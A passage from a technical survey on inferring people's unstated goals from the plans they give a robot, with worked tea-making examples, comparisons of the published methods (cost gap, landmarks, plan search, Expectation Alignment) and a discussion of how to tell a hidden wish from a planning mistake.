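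The observer doesn't need to know the person's exact model. The program collects the bottlenecks of every model that the person might have, and replacing the chance outcomes reduces even an infinite set of models to a finite one. Tulli and colleagues call it a weak assumption that the set contains the person's model, since the set could include every model that the states allow. But a set that large would make the list of candidates useless. For almost any state, there is a conceivable model in which every route passes through it, so nearly every state would become a candidate. The method therefore needs a fairly narrow idea of what the person believes, though not as exact a model as the cost gap does.

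The robot then looks for the largest groups of candidates that it can achieve together:

1. Check whether any course of action in the robot's own model is sure to pass through all the candidates before it reaches the goal.
2. If there is one, keep the whole set.
3. Otherwise, remove one candidate and check again, trying each candidate in turn.
4. Repeat with smaller sets until the check succeeds or no candidates are left.

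The text describes a further check that nothing can be added to a group, but the printed pseudocode omits this check. Without it, the procedure can return a group that is part of a larger achievable one. If the robot can achieve all the candidates, it doesn't need to know which ones the person wants. Otherwise, it asks the person, starting with any candidate it can't achieve at all.

Tulli and colleagues tested this strategy on simulated grids in their 2025 preprint, comparing it with asking about every bottleneck. On 4 × 4 grids, it reduced the average number of questions from 3.7–4.8 to 2.0–3.3. On 8 × 8 grids, it reduced the average from 11.6 to 3.2 in three of the four environments. In the fourth, which has four rooms joined by doorways, asking about every bottleneck also took only 3.2 questions. Finding the achievable groups on the 8 × 8 grids took more than five minutes. The averages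 are rough because each setting had only three runs. The experiments measure how many questions the robot saves, but not how often people's unstated wishes are bottlenecks, because the method assumes that they always are.

The idea also works for the tea task if the observer tests fluents instead of whole states. The water can boil at almost any point, so few combinations of fluents occur in every plan, but the landmark "water boiled" does. The table shows what each method finds, depending on what the tea drinker knew.

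| | Person knew about the poor leaves | Person never thought of them |
|---|---|---|
| Cost gap | Good leaves and the ladder | Nothing |
| Unavoidable fluents | Leaves in hand, water boiled | Leaves in hand, water boiled, good leaves, and the ladder fluents |

For fluents that stay true, the two methods never pick out the same one in the same model. If a lasting fluent is unavoidable, the cheapest plan for the stated goal already achieves it, so adding it to the goal does not explain any of the extra cost. An observer who is unsure what the person knew would have to run both methods. Neither would find the green tea, which is avoidable and adds no cost.

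### Wishes about the route

The tourist's wish to see the city centre concerns the route, and by the end of the trip the tourist is at the museum and no longer in the centre. The final state contains no trace of the wish unless the model records it in a lasting fluent, as "ladder climbed" does in the tea task. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite work by Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith from 2009 for this technique. Three kinds of fluent cover the common cases:

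- "centre visited" becomes true on arrival in the centre, and no action deletes it;
- "motorway never used" is true at the start, driving on the motorway deletes it, and no action restores it;
- "centre visited before the river" becomes true on arrival in the centre only if the traveller has not yet crossed the river.

Adding a fluent for the negation of an existing one is not enough to express a "never" condition, because "not on the motorway" is true at the end of any trip that leaves the motorway before reaching the museum.

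With these fluents in the model, the observer can score a wish about the route in the ordinary way. Suppose a driver asks only to get to the museum, and takes a coast road that costs 5 when the motorway costs 3. Either "coast road used" or "motorway never used" explains the gap of 2, so the driver may love the coast or hate the motorway. If the driver also knows a back road that costs 4, avoiding the motorway explains only one unit of the gap and its score falls to 0.37, while the coast road still scores 1. If the model had neither fluent, nothing true at the end of the plan would explain the gap.

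Someone has to choose which of these fluents to include, because 20 places give 380 fluents of the form "this place before that one", and each added fluent can double the number of states. Tulli and colleagues' check multiplies the states in the same way, because it copies every state for each combination of candidates already visited.

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, removes the need to add a fluent for every possible ordering. *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2021) uses candidate goals written in such a language, which the observer still has to list. Two candidates can contain the same conditions in a different order, and the recogniser separates them partly by penalising a goal if two successive observations do not occur in that order in any of the ways of achieving it. Most of the computation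 goes into finding how to achieve each candidate, so the total grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

### Proposing goals instead of listing them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method generates candidates as it goes along. It assumes that people know which subgoals tend to occur together, so that a boiled kettle suggests tea. In their word-building task, a language model trained on sequences of letters completes the partial words on the table. The method repeats the following steps after each action:

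1. Propose N complete goals that fit what the person has built so far.
2. Weight each new goal by its prior and by how well a roughly efficient plan for it explains all the actions so far, then divide by the probability of proposing it.
3. Update the weights of the earlier goals with the latest action.
4. Draw N goals at random from the whole collection according to weight, and merge any duplicates.

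The division in step 2 keeps a goal from gaining weight just because it comes to mind easily. In one example, someone puts I on top of N and K, which suggests "pink", and then puts T on top of P. "Pink" is still a natural completion, but someone who wanted to spell it would not have covered the P, so its weight drops.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method's guesses with those of 100 people, each of whom saw 8 of 16 scenarios and could name any English word of three to eight letters. The blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 words. The table shows how closely each method matched people's average guesses, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions.

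| Method | Match with people |
|---|---|
| Proposals weighted by plans, N = 2 | 0.35 |
| Exact inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposals without weighting | 0.30–0.32 |
| One half of the people against the other half | 0.44 |

The weighting also improved accuracy, raising the average probability of the true word from 0.13–0.14 to 0.16–0.18 when proposals completed the tower last touched. The method was worse than exact inference at avoiding some false leads. In one scenario, the early moves suggested "atom" and "custom" but served only to prepare for another word. People and the method with two samples both kept these guesses too long. Using more samples reduced the problem.

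A complete plan already gives the observer a list of fluents, so proposals are more useful for choosing which sets of fluents to test. In the parcel example, a proposer that used the fact that deliveries often come in pairs would suggest both together, and one planner run would show that they explain the whole gap. Testing 200 proposed sets takes 200 runs, while testing every pair of 69 fluents takes 2,346 and testing every set takes far more. The observer would still need a prior, because a proposer could also suggest the deliveries and the log together.

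Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using large language models to learn which subgoals go together. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) uses language models more directly, to add goals to a list during a conversation, maintain beliefs about them, and remove those that seem unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. Removing undesirable goals may be sensible for a robot that has to act, but it can distort the inference. If the person does want something undesirable, the plan still includes the effort spent on it, and that effort will be attributed to whichever remaining goal shares the most actions with the removed one.

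## Telling an unstated goal from a planning mistake

The ladder plan may not be a sign of a wish at all. The person might want tea of any kind, know about the poor leaves, and still hand over a plan that costs twice as much as necessary, perhaps because the ladder came to mind first. A robot that then looks for a way to reach the good leaves is serving a wish that nobody has. (Someone with a false belief about the kitchen can also make a costly plan, but it may be the best plan that person knows.)

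The formula for the odds on a single fluent already weighs these two explanations. Suppose the wish for good leaves has a prior of 0.1, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Good leaves explain all three units of the gap, and the odds after seeing the plan are

(1/9) × exp(3β).

| β | Ladder plans for every 100 short plans, if the person only wants tea | Posterior for good leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41 | 0.21 |
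| 1 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

With the same plan, model and prior, the ladder is probably a mistake at β = 0.3 and almost certainly reflects an unstated goal at β = 2. The two explanations are equally likely at β = ln(9)/3, about 0.73.

The middle column expresses β as the number of ladder plans that someone who only wants tea would produce for every 100 short ones, which is easier to judge than β itself. If that number would be more than about 11, a mistake is the better explanation.

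These figures compare the ladder plan with the short plan alone. Dividing by the total for both plans, as in the first worked example, gives 0.28, 0.70 and 0.98. This division is necessary when β is uncertain, because the total changes with β.

### Where values of β come from

Usually someone just picks a value for β. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, note that Ramírez's doctoral thesis and the code for the 2010 method set β to 1 and leave any other choice to the developer. The thesis describes β as a way to soften the assumption that people minimise cost, but most papers that use the method hardly discuss β.

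In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) fitted a parameter like β to people's guesses about an agent's goal in two puzzles. The best value was 0.125 in one and 2 in the other. In the tea task, these values would give posteriors of 0.21 and 0.98.

Neither number is a good estimate for someone making tea. The parameter applies to each action separately instead of to a whole plan, and 0.125 was the lowest value tested, so the best fit may be lower. The fit also measures how much waste observers expect from an agent, which may differ from how much people produce. But the sixteenfold difference between two puzzles is a good reason not to use a β fitted to one kind of task for another.

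### Why one plan can't settle it

If the person has only these two plans to choose from, an observer can't determine β from the ladder plan alone. If the person wants good leaves, only the ladder plan works, so every value of β fits equally well. If the person only wants tea, the ladder plan is most probable when β is close to zero, meaning the person hardly cares about cost. The plan therefore fits both a careful person who also wants good leaves and a careless person who only wants tea, and nothing else in it could separate them.

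Giving β its own prior moves the problem but does not remove it. Suppose that each person is equally likely to be careless (β = 0.3) or careful (β = 2), and that carelessness is independent of liking good tea.

| Person | Prior | After one ladder plan | After five ladder plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, only wants tea | 0.45 | 0.563 | 0.009 |
| Careful, only wants tea | 0.45 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |
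| Careless, wants good leaves | 0.05 | 0.216 | 0.495 |
| Careful, wants good leaves | 0.05 | 0.216 | 0.495 |

After one plan, the probability that the person wants good leaves is 0.43, and the probability that they are careless has risen from 0.50 to 0.78. A different split between careless and careful people would change both figures.

Five ladder plans in a row raise the probability of the wish to 0.99. The Boltzmann rule never makes a costlier plan more probable than a cheaper one, so someone who only wants tea would take the ladder at most half the time, whatever the value of β. However, this calculation assumes that the person makes a fresh choice every morning. Someone who missed the short plan on Monday may repeat Monday's plan for the rest of the week. If all five plans come from one decision, they count as one plan, and the probability stays at 0.43.

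Other tasks are more informative, especially those in which the observer knows everything the person wanted. Suppose the observer has records of 20 such tasks, each with a short plan and a plan that costs three units more, and the person chose the costlier plan in 4 of them. The observer can use that frequency, 0.2, as the probability that the person would produce the ladder plan by mistake. The posterior for good leaves is then

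0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36.

If the person chose the less efficient plan only once in 20 tasks, the posterior is 0.69. The observer needs β only to extend the result to gaps of other sizes. If the person chose the less efficient plan four times in 20, β is ln(16/4)/3, or about 0.46, which predicts that the person would waste six units about one time in 17. That prediction depends on the Boltzmann assumption, and the estimate is only useful if the earlier tasks were about as hard to plan as making tea. If the records contain no inefficient plans, the estimate of β is infinite. Adding 1 to each count, as Gusmão and colleagues do for their priors, reduces it to about 1.

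The observer can also watch for a change in the kitchen that helps distinguish a wish for the good leaves from a habit of using the ladder. If somebody moves the leaves to the low shelf, a person who wants them no longer needs the ladder, but someone who uses it out of habit may keep fetching it.

### Lowering β when the plan fits no goal

Masters and Sardina wanted a recogniser that becomes less confident when behaviour makes little sense, so they needed a definition of irrational behaviour that doesn't depend on knowing the goal. In their example, a cook may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasteful unless the goal is boiled potatoes, but heating the oven is wasteful for all three goals, so an observer can call it irrational without knowing what the cook wants. They call one sequence of actions strictly less rational than another if every candidate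 goal costs more to reach through the first sequence than through the second.

The 2010 formula changes the probabilities in the wrong direction for such behaviour. In one example, a walker on a grid heads straight for one of three destinations and then starts walking in loops, returning to the same cell each time. The loops bring the walker no closer to any of the destinations, yet with β = 0.1, the probability of the leading destination rises from 0.42 before the loops to 0.47 after one and 0.48 after two.

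The cause is the 1 in the denominator of 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), which matters most when Δ is small. In the tea task with all six actions observed and β = 1, Δ is 0 for good leaves and 3 for plain tea, so the likelihoods differ by a factor of 10.5. Two useless steps would raise the Δ values to 2 and 5 and the factor to 17.8. Without the 1, the factor is 20 in both cases. Masters and Sardina therefore switch to the plain exponential, which is also the form of the fluent score.

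They then let β depend on the behaviour. Their rationality measure applies Vered and colleagues' cost ratio to each goal and takes the highest result:

RM = the largest value, over all candidate goals G, of c(G) / c(G, O).

RM equals 1 if the observed actions fit an optimal plan for at least one goal, and falls as the actions become more wasteful for every goal. The new value of β is RM raised to the power γ, a positive constant that determines how quickly confidence drops. Changing β doesn't affect the ranking of the goals.

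With γ = 2, the probability of the looping walker's leading destination falls from 0.98 before the loops to 0.58 after one loop and 0.43 after two. By the tenth visit to the cell, all three destinations are at about one third. In another example, where a walker zigzags across the grid, the 2010 formula with β fixed at 1 gives one destination a probability of 0.98 and, a few observations later, gives another 0.995. The adjusted formula gives the three destinations 0.29, 0.35 and 0.36 by the end of the zigzag.

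One of their theorems is slightly too strong. It states that the difference between any two goals' probabilities shrinks as behaviour becomes strictly less rational. In their own looping example, the difference between the two trailing destinations grows from 0.02 to 0.16 after one loop, because both gain probability from the leader. When the extra cost is the same for every goal, the ratio of any two goals' probabilities does move towards 1.

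The measure helps only a little with the tea drinker. The ladder plan is optimal for tea from good leaves, so RM is 1, β stays at 1 and the posterior stays at 0.69. If good leaves were not on the list of candidates, the same plan would have an RM of 3/6. A plan therefore counts as perfectly rational whenever it is optimal for some candidate goal, which assumes that the ladder was not a mistake when that is what we are trying to find out.

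It does detect waste that no candidate explains. If the plan boils the water twice, RM is 6/7, β falls to 0.73, and the posterior for good leaves falls from 0.69 to 0.50. This is sensible, since a person who wastes one step may have wasted the others too. But the size of the drop depends on γ, which the observer still has to choose. The posterior would be 0.59 with γ = 1 and 0.36 with γ = 4. Like β itself, the upper limit of 1 on β also depends on the unit of cost.

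Masters and Sardina suggest using the measure from one problem to predict how wasteful the same person will be on the next. This seems the better use of the measure for inferring hidden goals, provided the observer knows the full goals of the earlier tasks.

### Planners that look only a few steps ahead

All these formulas depend only on how much effort a plan wastes, not on how the effort is wasted. Suppose someone who wants plain tea sends the robot to a locked pantry, back for the key, and to the pantry again. That plan could have the same gap of 3 as the ladder plan, and so the same probability under the Boltzmann assumption. But it is a more plausible mistake than the ladder plan, because a person who plans a few steps at a time could easily forget the key. It is harder to see why that person would fetch, place and climb a ladder when none of those steps brings plain tea any closer.

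Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model how such mistakes arise. Their agent plans part of the way, acts, and plans again:

1. If the current plan covers the present situation, the agent carries out its next action.
2. If not, the agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops thinking. The average was 38 in the main experiments.
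3. The agent searches forward from where it is. It favours states with a low value of f, the cost of reaching the state plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal, and examines each with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). (This γ controls the randomness of the search and has nothing to do with the γ above.)
4. When the search reaches the goal or uses up the budget, the agent adopts the plan to the last state it examined, even if that is only part of the way.

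Short-sighted plans come from the rough estimate. In a maze puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, each key opens one door and is then used up. An agent whose estimate ignores doors walks towards a gem and discovers too late that it needed another key.

The inference method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the program extends only the plans that have run out or no longer apply, and weights each guess by how well it predicted the observation. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weak ones. An optional step can bring back a discarded goal that has become plausible again, or replace a plan from about the point where it stopped matching the observations.

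They compared it with a version of the planner-based method that uses the plain exponential with β = 1. The table gives results for wasteful behaviour after three quarters of the actions. Accuracy is the fraction of problems in which the true goal ranked first.

| Domain (goals) | Accuracy, plan search | Accuracy, planner-based | Seconds per step, plan search | Seconds per step, planner-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
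| Taxi (3) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Block Words (5) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 39 |
| Intrusion Detection (20) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 27 | 330 |

The planner-based method was slower but more accurate in every domain, even though the wasteful behaviour came from the agent model that plan search assumes. But its accuracy figures don't show how confident it was. Halfway through the taxi problems, its accuracy was 1.00, but it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.35, barely more than the one-third that an equal split among the three goals would give.

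Plan search did better than the planner-based method on behaviour that can't succeed. In one maze, the agent uses its only key on a door that leads towards the blue gem, although it needed to collect two more keys first. Plan search infers that the blue gem is the goal. The planner-based method needs a plan from the current position to each goal, so once no gem is reachable, it gives them all equal probability. The planner-based method also recovers slowly when an agent turns back for a forgotten key, because the detour keeps counting against the true goal.

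These advantages matter less when a person hands over a complete plan. The plan reaches its end in the person's model, so there are no dead ends, and the observer has less need to keep pace with the person's actions. The agent model could still help estimate the odds. An observer could run it many times with plain tea as the goal, count how often it produces something like the ladder plan, and use that frequency in place of exp(−3β). The forgotten key and the ladder would then no longer get the same probability merely because they waste the same effort.

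That would replace one assumption with several, since the model needs two settings for the search budget, one for randomness, and a way of estimating distance. Some wrong settings do little harm, but others coincide with large losses in accuracy. In Block Words, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43 when the agents used a much cruder distance estimate than the one set in the program, partly because their behaviour became more random. On plans made by five volunteers, accuracy was 0.79 in the maze and 0.73 in Block Words.

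### How people read other people's mistakes

People also have to tell unstated goals from planning mistakes, so their judgments give some idea of which assumptions work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot in which people watched ten maze runs and judged which gem the agent wanted. The paper's main text reports eight participants, but its supplement reports five. The average judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of a plan-search model and at 0.51 with those of a model that puts Boltzmann noise on each action.

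Alanqary and colleagues extended the agent model and tested it on more people. Besides planning short-sightedly, their agent can take an action it didn't intend or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In their example, someone who leaves home without their keys and turns back after one step seems to have made a slip in action, but if they reach the bus stop before turning back, they seem to have failed to plan.

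In the maze experiment, 18 participants (after exclusions) watched 16 animated runs and, at certain points, chose the gem or gems they thought were most likely to be the agent's goal. In one run, the agent uses its last key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. People recognised red as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although the agent could no longer reach it. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. Across all runs, the full model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.87.

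The second experiment used lettered blocks and five possible words, with 27 people after exclusions. In one run, the agent spelled "paer" and later corrected it to "pear". People named "pear" once all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's correlation here was 0.86.

The full model fitted best overall in both experiments, but not for every kind of mistake. In the maze, models with only action noise fitted slips of action slightly better. In the block task, the Boltzmann model did well on short-sighted plans, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves. Alanqary and colleagues tuned each model's settings to the same judgments they used to compare the models, which tends to favour models with more settings. They checked for this by varying the settings, and the full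 model's advantage largely held.

The participants were good at noticing mistakes. When asked about the last two runs they had seen, they reported a mistake in 81% of the maze runs and 70% of the block runs that had one, with no false alarms. But in the block task they correctly described slips of action only 20% of the time. People seem able to infer a goal correctly without knowing what went wrong.

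Other evidence is mixed on whether goals are easier to infer from efficient behaviour. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* cites 2018 experiments by Berkovitz in which people often recognised a goal quickly and correctly from motion that was far from optimal, and took longer with optimal motion. In Vered and colleagues' study, however, people did worse than the recogniser on detours. These results need not conflict, because a detour can make a goal obvious if it rules out the alternatives, or harder to recognise if it passes close to them.

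None of these experiments let participants answer "the stated goal and something else." They test whether people can choose between complete goals despite mistakes, not whether people take wasted effort as a sign of an additional goal. Baker and colleagues' 2009 models come closer because they can explain a detour by a subgoal or a change of goal. The goal could also change in the tea task. Someone could start writing a plan to get good leaves, decide that any tea will do, and leave the ladder steps in.

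### Why behaviour alone can't decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation would be enough to tell an unstated goal from a planning mistake. They divide a person into two unknown parts. The reward function R specifies how much the person values each action in each state. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, whether well or badly. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), but is assumed to know exactly what the person would do in every possible state.

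This still leaves every reward function possible. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed behaviour. Three combinations show how strange the possibilities are:

- the person values nothing and follows a fixed routine;
- the person values each of their own actions for its own sake and always takes the most rewarding one;
- the person dislikes each of those actions and always takes the least rewarding one.

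In science, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Their argument has four steps:

1. Running any such program produces the behaviour, so no combination can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
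2. A programmer can turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three strange combinations by adding a few lines. They are therefore about as simple as a combination can be.
3. Reversing both the values and the planner also takes only a few lines. A person with the opposite values who always fails to achieve them is about as simple as the real person.
4. A believable account of someone's values and biases contains much more detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore probably longer than the strange accounts.

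A preference for simplicity would then favour the strange combinations. The argument depends on a programming language in which the extra lines are few. Armstrong and Mindermann present the last step as a conjecture supported by examples. The third step is damaging even without the last one, because it leaves a person's values and their exact opposites about equally simple.

An assistant could do badly in practice, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

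The cost-gap method rules out these conclusions by assumption. It assumes that β is positive, so nobody prefers costlier plans, and that the hidden goal includes the stated goal, so nobody who asks for tea secretly wants to avoid it. A hidden goal made up of everything the plan achieved is much like valuing every action for its own sake, and only a prior keeps it from ranking first. These assumptions are reasonable, but no plan could show that they are true. They also allow the ladder to be explained by either carelessness or a wish for good leaves, so the answer still depends on β.

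### Adding assumptions or data

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, even though the same result applies to them, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for the smallest set that would be enough to make such judgments.

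One candidate assumption is that people plan with a limited search budget. The close match between plan search and human judgments suggests that people assume something similar about each other, but it doesn't show that the people they watch actually plan this way. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related idea, that many biases are efficient ways to use limited thinking power, but consider it extremely difficult to apply in practice. They call it a promising first try to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it using data from systematically irrational behaviour.

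In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) drop the assumption that the actor behaves efficiently. They collect examples of behaviour for each candidate goal, train a separate model to imitate each set, and choose the goal whose model best predicts the new actions. In their example, a person can reach the grocery by two equally short routes but always takes the one through a park. If the person starts along the other route, a cost-based recogniser can't distinguish the grocery from the workplace as the goal, while one trained on earlier walks ranks the workplace as more likely.

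In one test, an agent on a small grid made useless turns before every move. The imitation methods learned each model from seven examples, while the comparison program learned efficient behaviour by trial and error. Scores account for both missed and mistaken identifications, and a perfect score is 1. With six possible goals and 30% of the actions observed, the simplest imitation method scored 0.84 and the comparison program 0.57. With two goals and 10% observed, the comparison program scored slightly higher, 0.83 to 0.80. When agents followed a consistently preferred route, Elhadad and colleagues report that imitation was almost perfect, while the comparison program did little better than chance.

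Someone has labelled each example with the goal it served, which observation alone can't establish. But the labels also determine what counts as a bias. Elhadad and colleagues treat the walk through the park as a bias in how the person gets to the grocery. It could equally be an unstated goal, since the person may want to see the park. The walks themselves don't show which description is right, and a robot sent to the grocery on the person's behalf would need to know.

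Labels that record only stated goals would make hidden goals harder to find. Suppose an observer has many records labelled "tea", and in 10% of them the person wanted good leaves without saying so and used the ladder. With β = 1, people who only wanted tea would use the ladder in about 5% of their plans, so it would appear in about 14% of all the records. A program that assumed everyone wanted only tea would estimate the rate of mistakes at 14%, and its posterior for good leaves would fall from 0.70 to 0.44. The error would grow as more people left the wish unstated. Avoiding it would require records from people whose full wishes were already known.

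## When the observer has the person's beliefs or motives wrong

Every cost in the fluent score comes from the person's model, which Mechergui and Sreedharan assume the observer already has. In practice the observer has to guess what the person believes, and a wrong guess about a single action can make an uninformative plan look like strong evidence.

If the tea drinker never noticed the poor leaves, the cost gap is 0 and the ladder plan is no evidence of a wish for good leaves. An observer who wrongly assumes the drinker knew about the poor leaves computes a gap of 3. With β = 1 and a prior of 0.1, this observer raises the probability of the wish to 0.69, when it should stay at 0.1.

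The opposite error makes the observer miss a real wish. If the person knows about the poor leaves and passes them up, but the observer thinks the person never noticed them, the observer computes a gap of 0 and leaves the probability at 0.1 when it should be 0.69.

An observer with a wrong model of the person can also mistake one wish for another. In the earlier example of the coast road, suppose the driver hates the motorway and has never heard of the back road. An observer who thinks the driver knows about the back road will conclude that the driver loves the coast.

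The size of the error is easy to work out. If the observer's optimal cost for the goal with the fluent is off by d₁, and the cost without it is off by d₂, the odds on the fluent are off by a factor of

exp(β(d₁ − d₂)).

In the first tea example, the observer's estimate of the cost of plain tea is 3 too low and the estimate for tea from good leaves is right, so the odds are about 20 times too high. If the observer instead thought that boiling water cost 2, both estimates would be 1 too high and the errors would cancel.

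Mechergui and Sreedharan didn't test such errors in their experiments, because they always gave the observer the person's exact model. They made that model by randomly deleting preconditions and delete effects from the robot's. Any plan that works for the robot still works after these deletions, so the simulated people could overestimate what was possible, but they never overlooked an easier option, as the tea drinker may have.

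### When the observer is unsure what the person knew

An observer can give each version of the person's model a probability instead of choosing one. Someone who only wants tea makes the ladder plan about 5% of the time if they know about the poor leaves, and every time if they don't. The table shows the posterior for good leaves, assuming that β = 1, the prior is 0.1, and knowing about the poor leaves is independent of wanting the good ones.

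| Probability that the person knew about the poor leaves | Posterior for good leaves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.10 |

(The top row is 0.70 instead of 0.69 because these figures count both the ladder plan and the short plan.)

A 10% chance that the person overlooked the poor leaves makes the ladder plan much weaker evidence that they want good leaves, and limits how strong that evidence can ever be. Someone who only wants tea would then choose the ladder plan at least 10% of the time, so the plan can favour good leaves by at most ten to one, however large the gap. If the prior probability that the person wants good leaves is 0.1, the posterior can't rise above 0.53.

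The same plan is also evidence about what the person knew. In the third row, the probability that they overlooked the poor leaves rises from 0.10 to 0.44, exactly as much as the probability that they want the good ones. The person would certainly choose the ladder plan under either explanation, so the plan is equally strong evidence for both.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

The observer can't determine the person's beliefs by choosing whichever ones best fit the plan. Any plan costs the least possible if the person believes that every step is necessary. An observer free to assume such beliefs would never find that a plan costs more than it should.

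Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, learn the beliefs from other tasks, whose goals the observer knows. They assume that people who act inefficiently are often acting sensibly on false beliefs about what their actions do. In their model, people choose each action by the Boltzmann rule, according to the reward that they themselves expect from it now and later. The method has three parts:

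1. Record the person's actions on several tasks with known rewards.
2. Find the believed effects of actions that make these records most probable, using the same beliefs for every task.
3. Use those beliefs to interpret what the person does on a new task.

The program needs more than one task to learn what the person thinks their actions do. If the person always heads for the same target, the program can explain everything by assuming they think any action leads straight to it. Observing them with different targets rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that the person only confuses which action does what, and never expects a result that no real action could produce.

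In simulations, the beliefs learned this way let a standard method recover the right rewards from misguided behaviour. Learning rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle learn beliefs without known rewards, but they found this too difficult in practice.

They also tested it on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The fitted beliefs described a slower game than the real one, which is consistent with players underestimating gravity. The program then used these beliefs to infer where each player was trying to go next and chose the action that would take the craft there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out"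 rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Nobody could check the fitted beliefs against the players' actual beliefs. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version. This distinction matters less for the cost gap, which depends on the options the person considered. Someone who knows about the poor leaves but doesn't think of them while planning will produce the same plan as someone who never saw them.

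*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) suggests learning the person's model with methods like this one, or like Gong and Zhang's 2020 method for learning rewards when people have biased beliefs about how a domain works. In the kitchen, the evidence could be as simple as an earlier request or remark. If the person once asked the robot to move the poor leaves to another shelf, they know the leaves exist. If they said that any tea would do and still supplied the ladder plan, they probably overlooked the poor leaves or planned badly.

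### Leaving the uncertainty in the model

An observer without such records can mark the parts of the model that are in doubt. In *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, Pereira (2020) uses action descriptions in which some preconditions and effects are marked as possible rather than certain, a notation that Nguyen and colleagues introduced for planning. Each possible precondition or effect either applies or doesn't, so k of them give 2^k complete models.

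Pereira studies observers with incomplete knowledge of the environment, but the same notation can represent incomplete knowledge of someone's beliefs. In the tea task, the observer could give "take poor leaves" a possible precondition that nobody can satisfy. If the precondition applies, the person doesn't have that option and plain tea costs 6. Otherwise, it costs 3.

Ten doubtful items give 1,024 models, too many to plan in separately for every candidate fluent, but two models are enough to bound the costs. One includes every possible add effect and leaves out every possible precondition and delete effect, which gives each goal its lowest cost. The other does the reverse and gives each goal its highest cost. For good leaves, the explained cost is between 6 − 6 = 0 and 6 − 3 = 3, so the observer can see that the conclusion depends on the doubtful item.

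Pereira extends landmark methods, which require no planning, to incomplete models. He tested the extended methods on models he had made incomplete by removing information. They were fast, and more accurate than the original methods at most levels of incompleteness. But like other landmark methods, they would not find a hidden goal behind a complete plan.

### Expectation Alignment

Expectation Alignment applies the idea of mismatched models to reward functions. The person supplies a reward function that they think will make the robot behave as they want, instead of a goal and a plan. The robot then uses the reward function and the person's beliefs to infer what the person expected.

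The setting is a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, and its occupancy frequency for a state measures how often a robot following the policy visits that state, with later visits counting for less. An expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison sign and a number. For example, ({puddle}, =, 0) means the robot must never enter the puddle, and ({door}, >, 0) means it must have some chance of reaching the door.

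Two definitions separate the person's view from the robot's:

- A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose meets all the expectations in the person's model.
- A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the robot's model breaks at least one expectation.

A person can choose a reward function that is exactly right according to their own beliefs and still get the wrong behaviour. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases no reward function avoids this. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the person believes the reverse. Any reward function that the person would accept makes the robot press the wrong switch.

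The example depends on the paper's formulation, which attaches each reward to an action in a state. The robot can't act once it reaches either end state, so the person can only reward pressing one switch or the other. If the person could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would work in both models. The example still shows why a robot should look for the outcome the person expected instead of copying the reward function, just as the robot that can't climb should look for good leaves instead of copying the ladder plan.

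The algorithm covers expectations of two kinds, states to avoid and states to visit. It assumes that the person expects the robot to follow some optimal policy and has checked that all of them would be acceptable. A state that any of these policies visits can't be one to avoid, and a state that any of them misses can't be one to visit. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. In the person's model, compute the best value obtainable under the stated reward function.
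2. For each state, use a linear program to check whether any optimal policy visits it. If none does, the state is a candidate to avoid.
3. Use another linear program to check whether any optimal policy misses it. If none does, the state is a candidate to visit.
4. In the robot's own model, look for a policy that respects every candidate. Give each one a variable that measures how far the policy violates it, and minimise the total.
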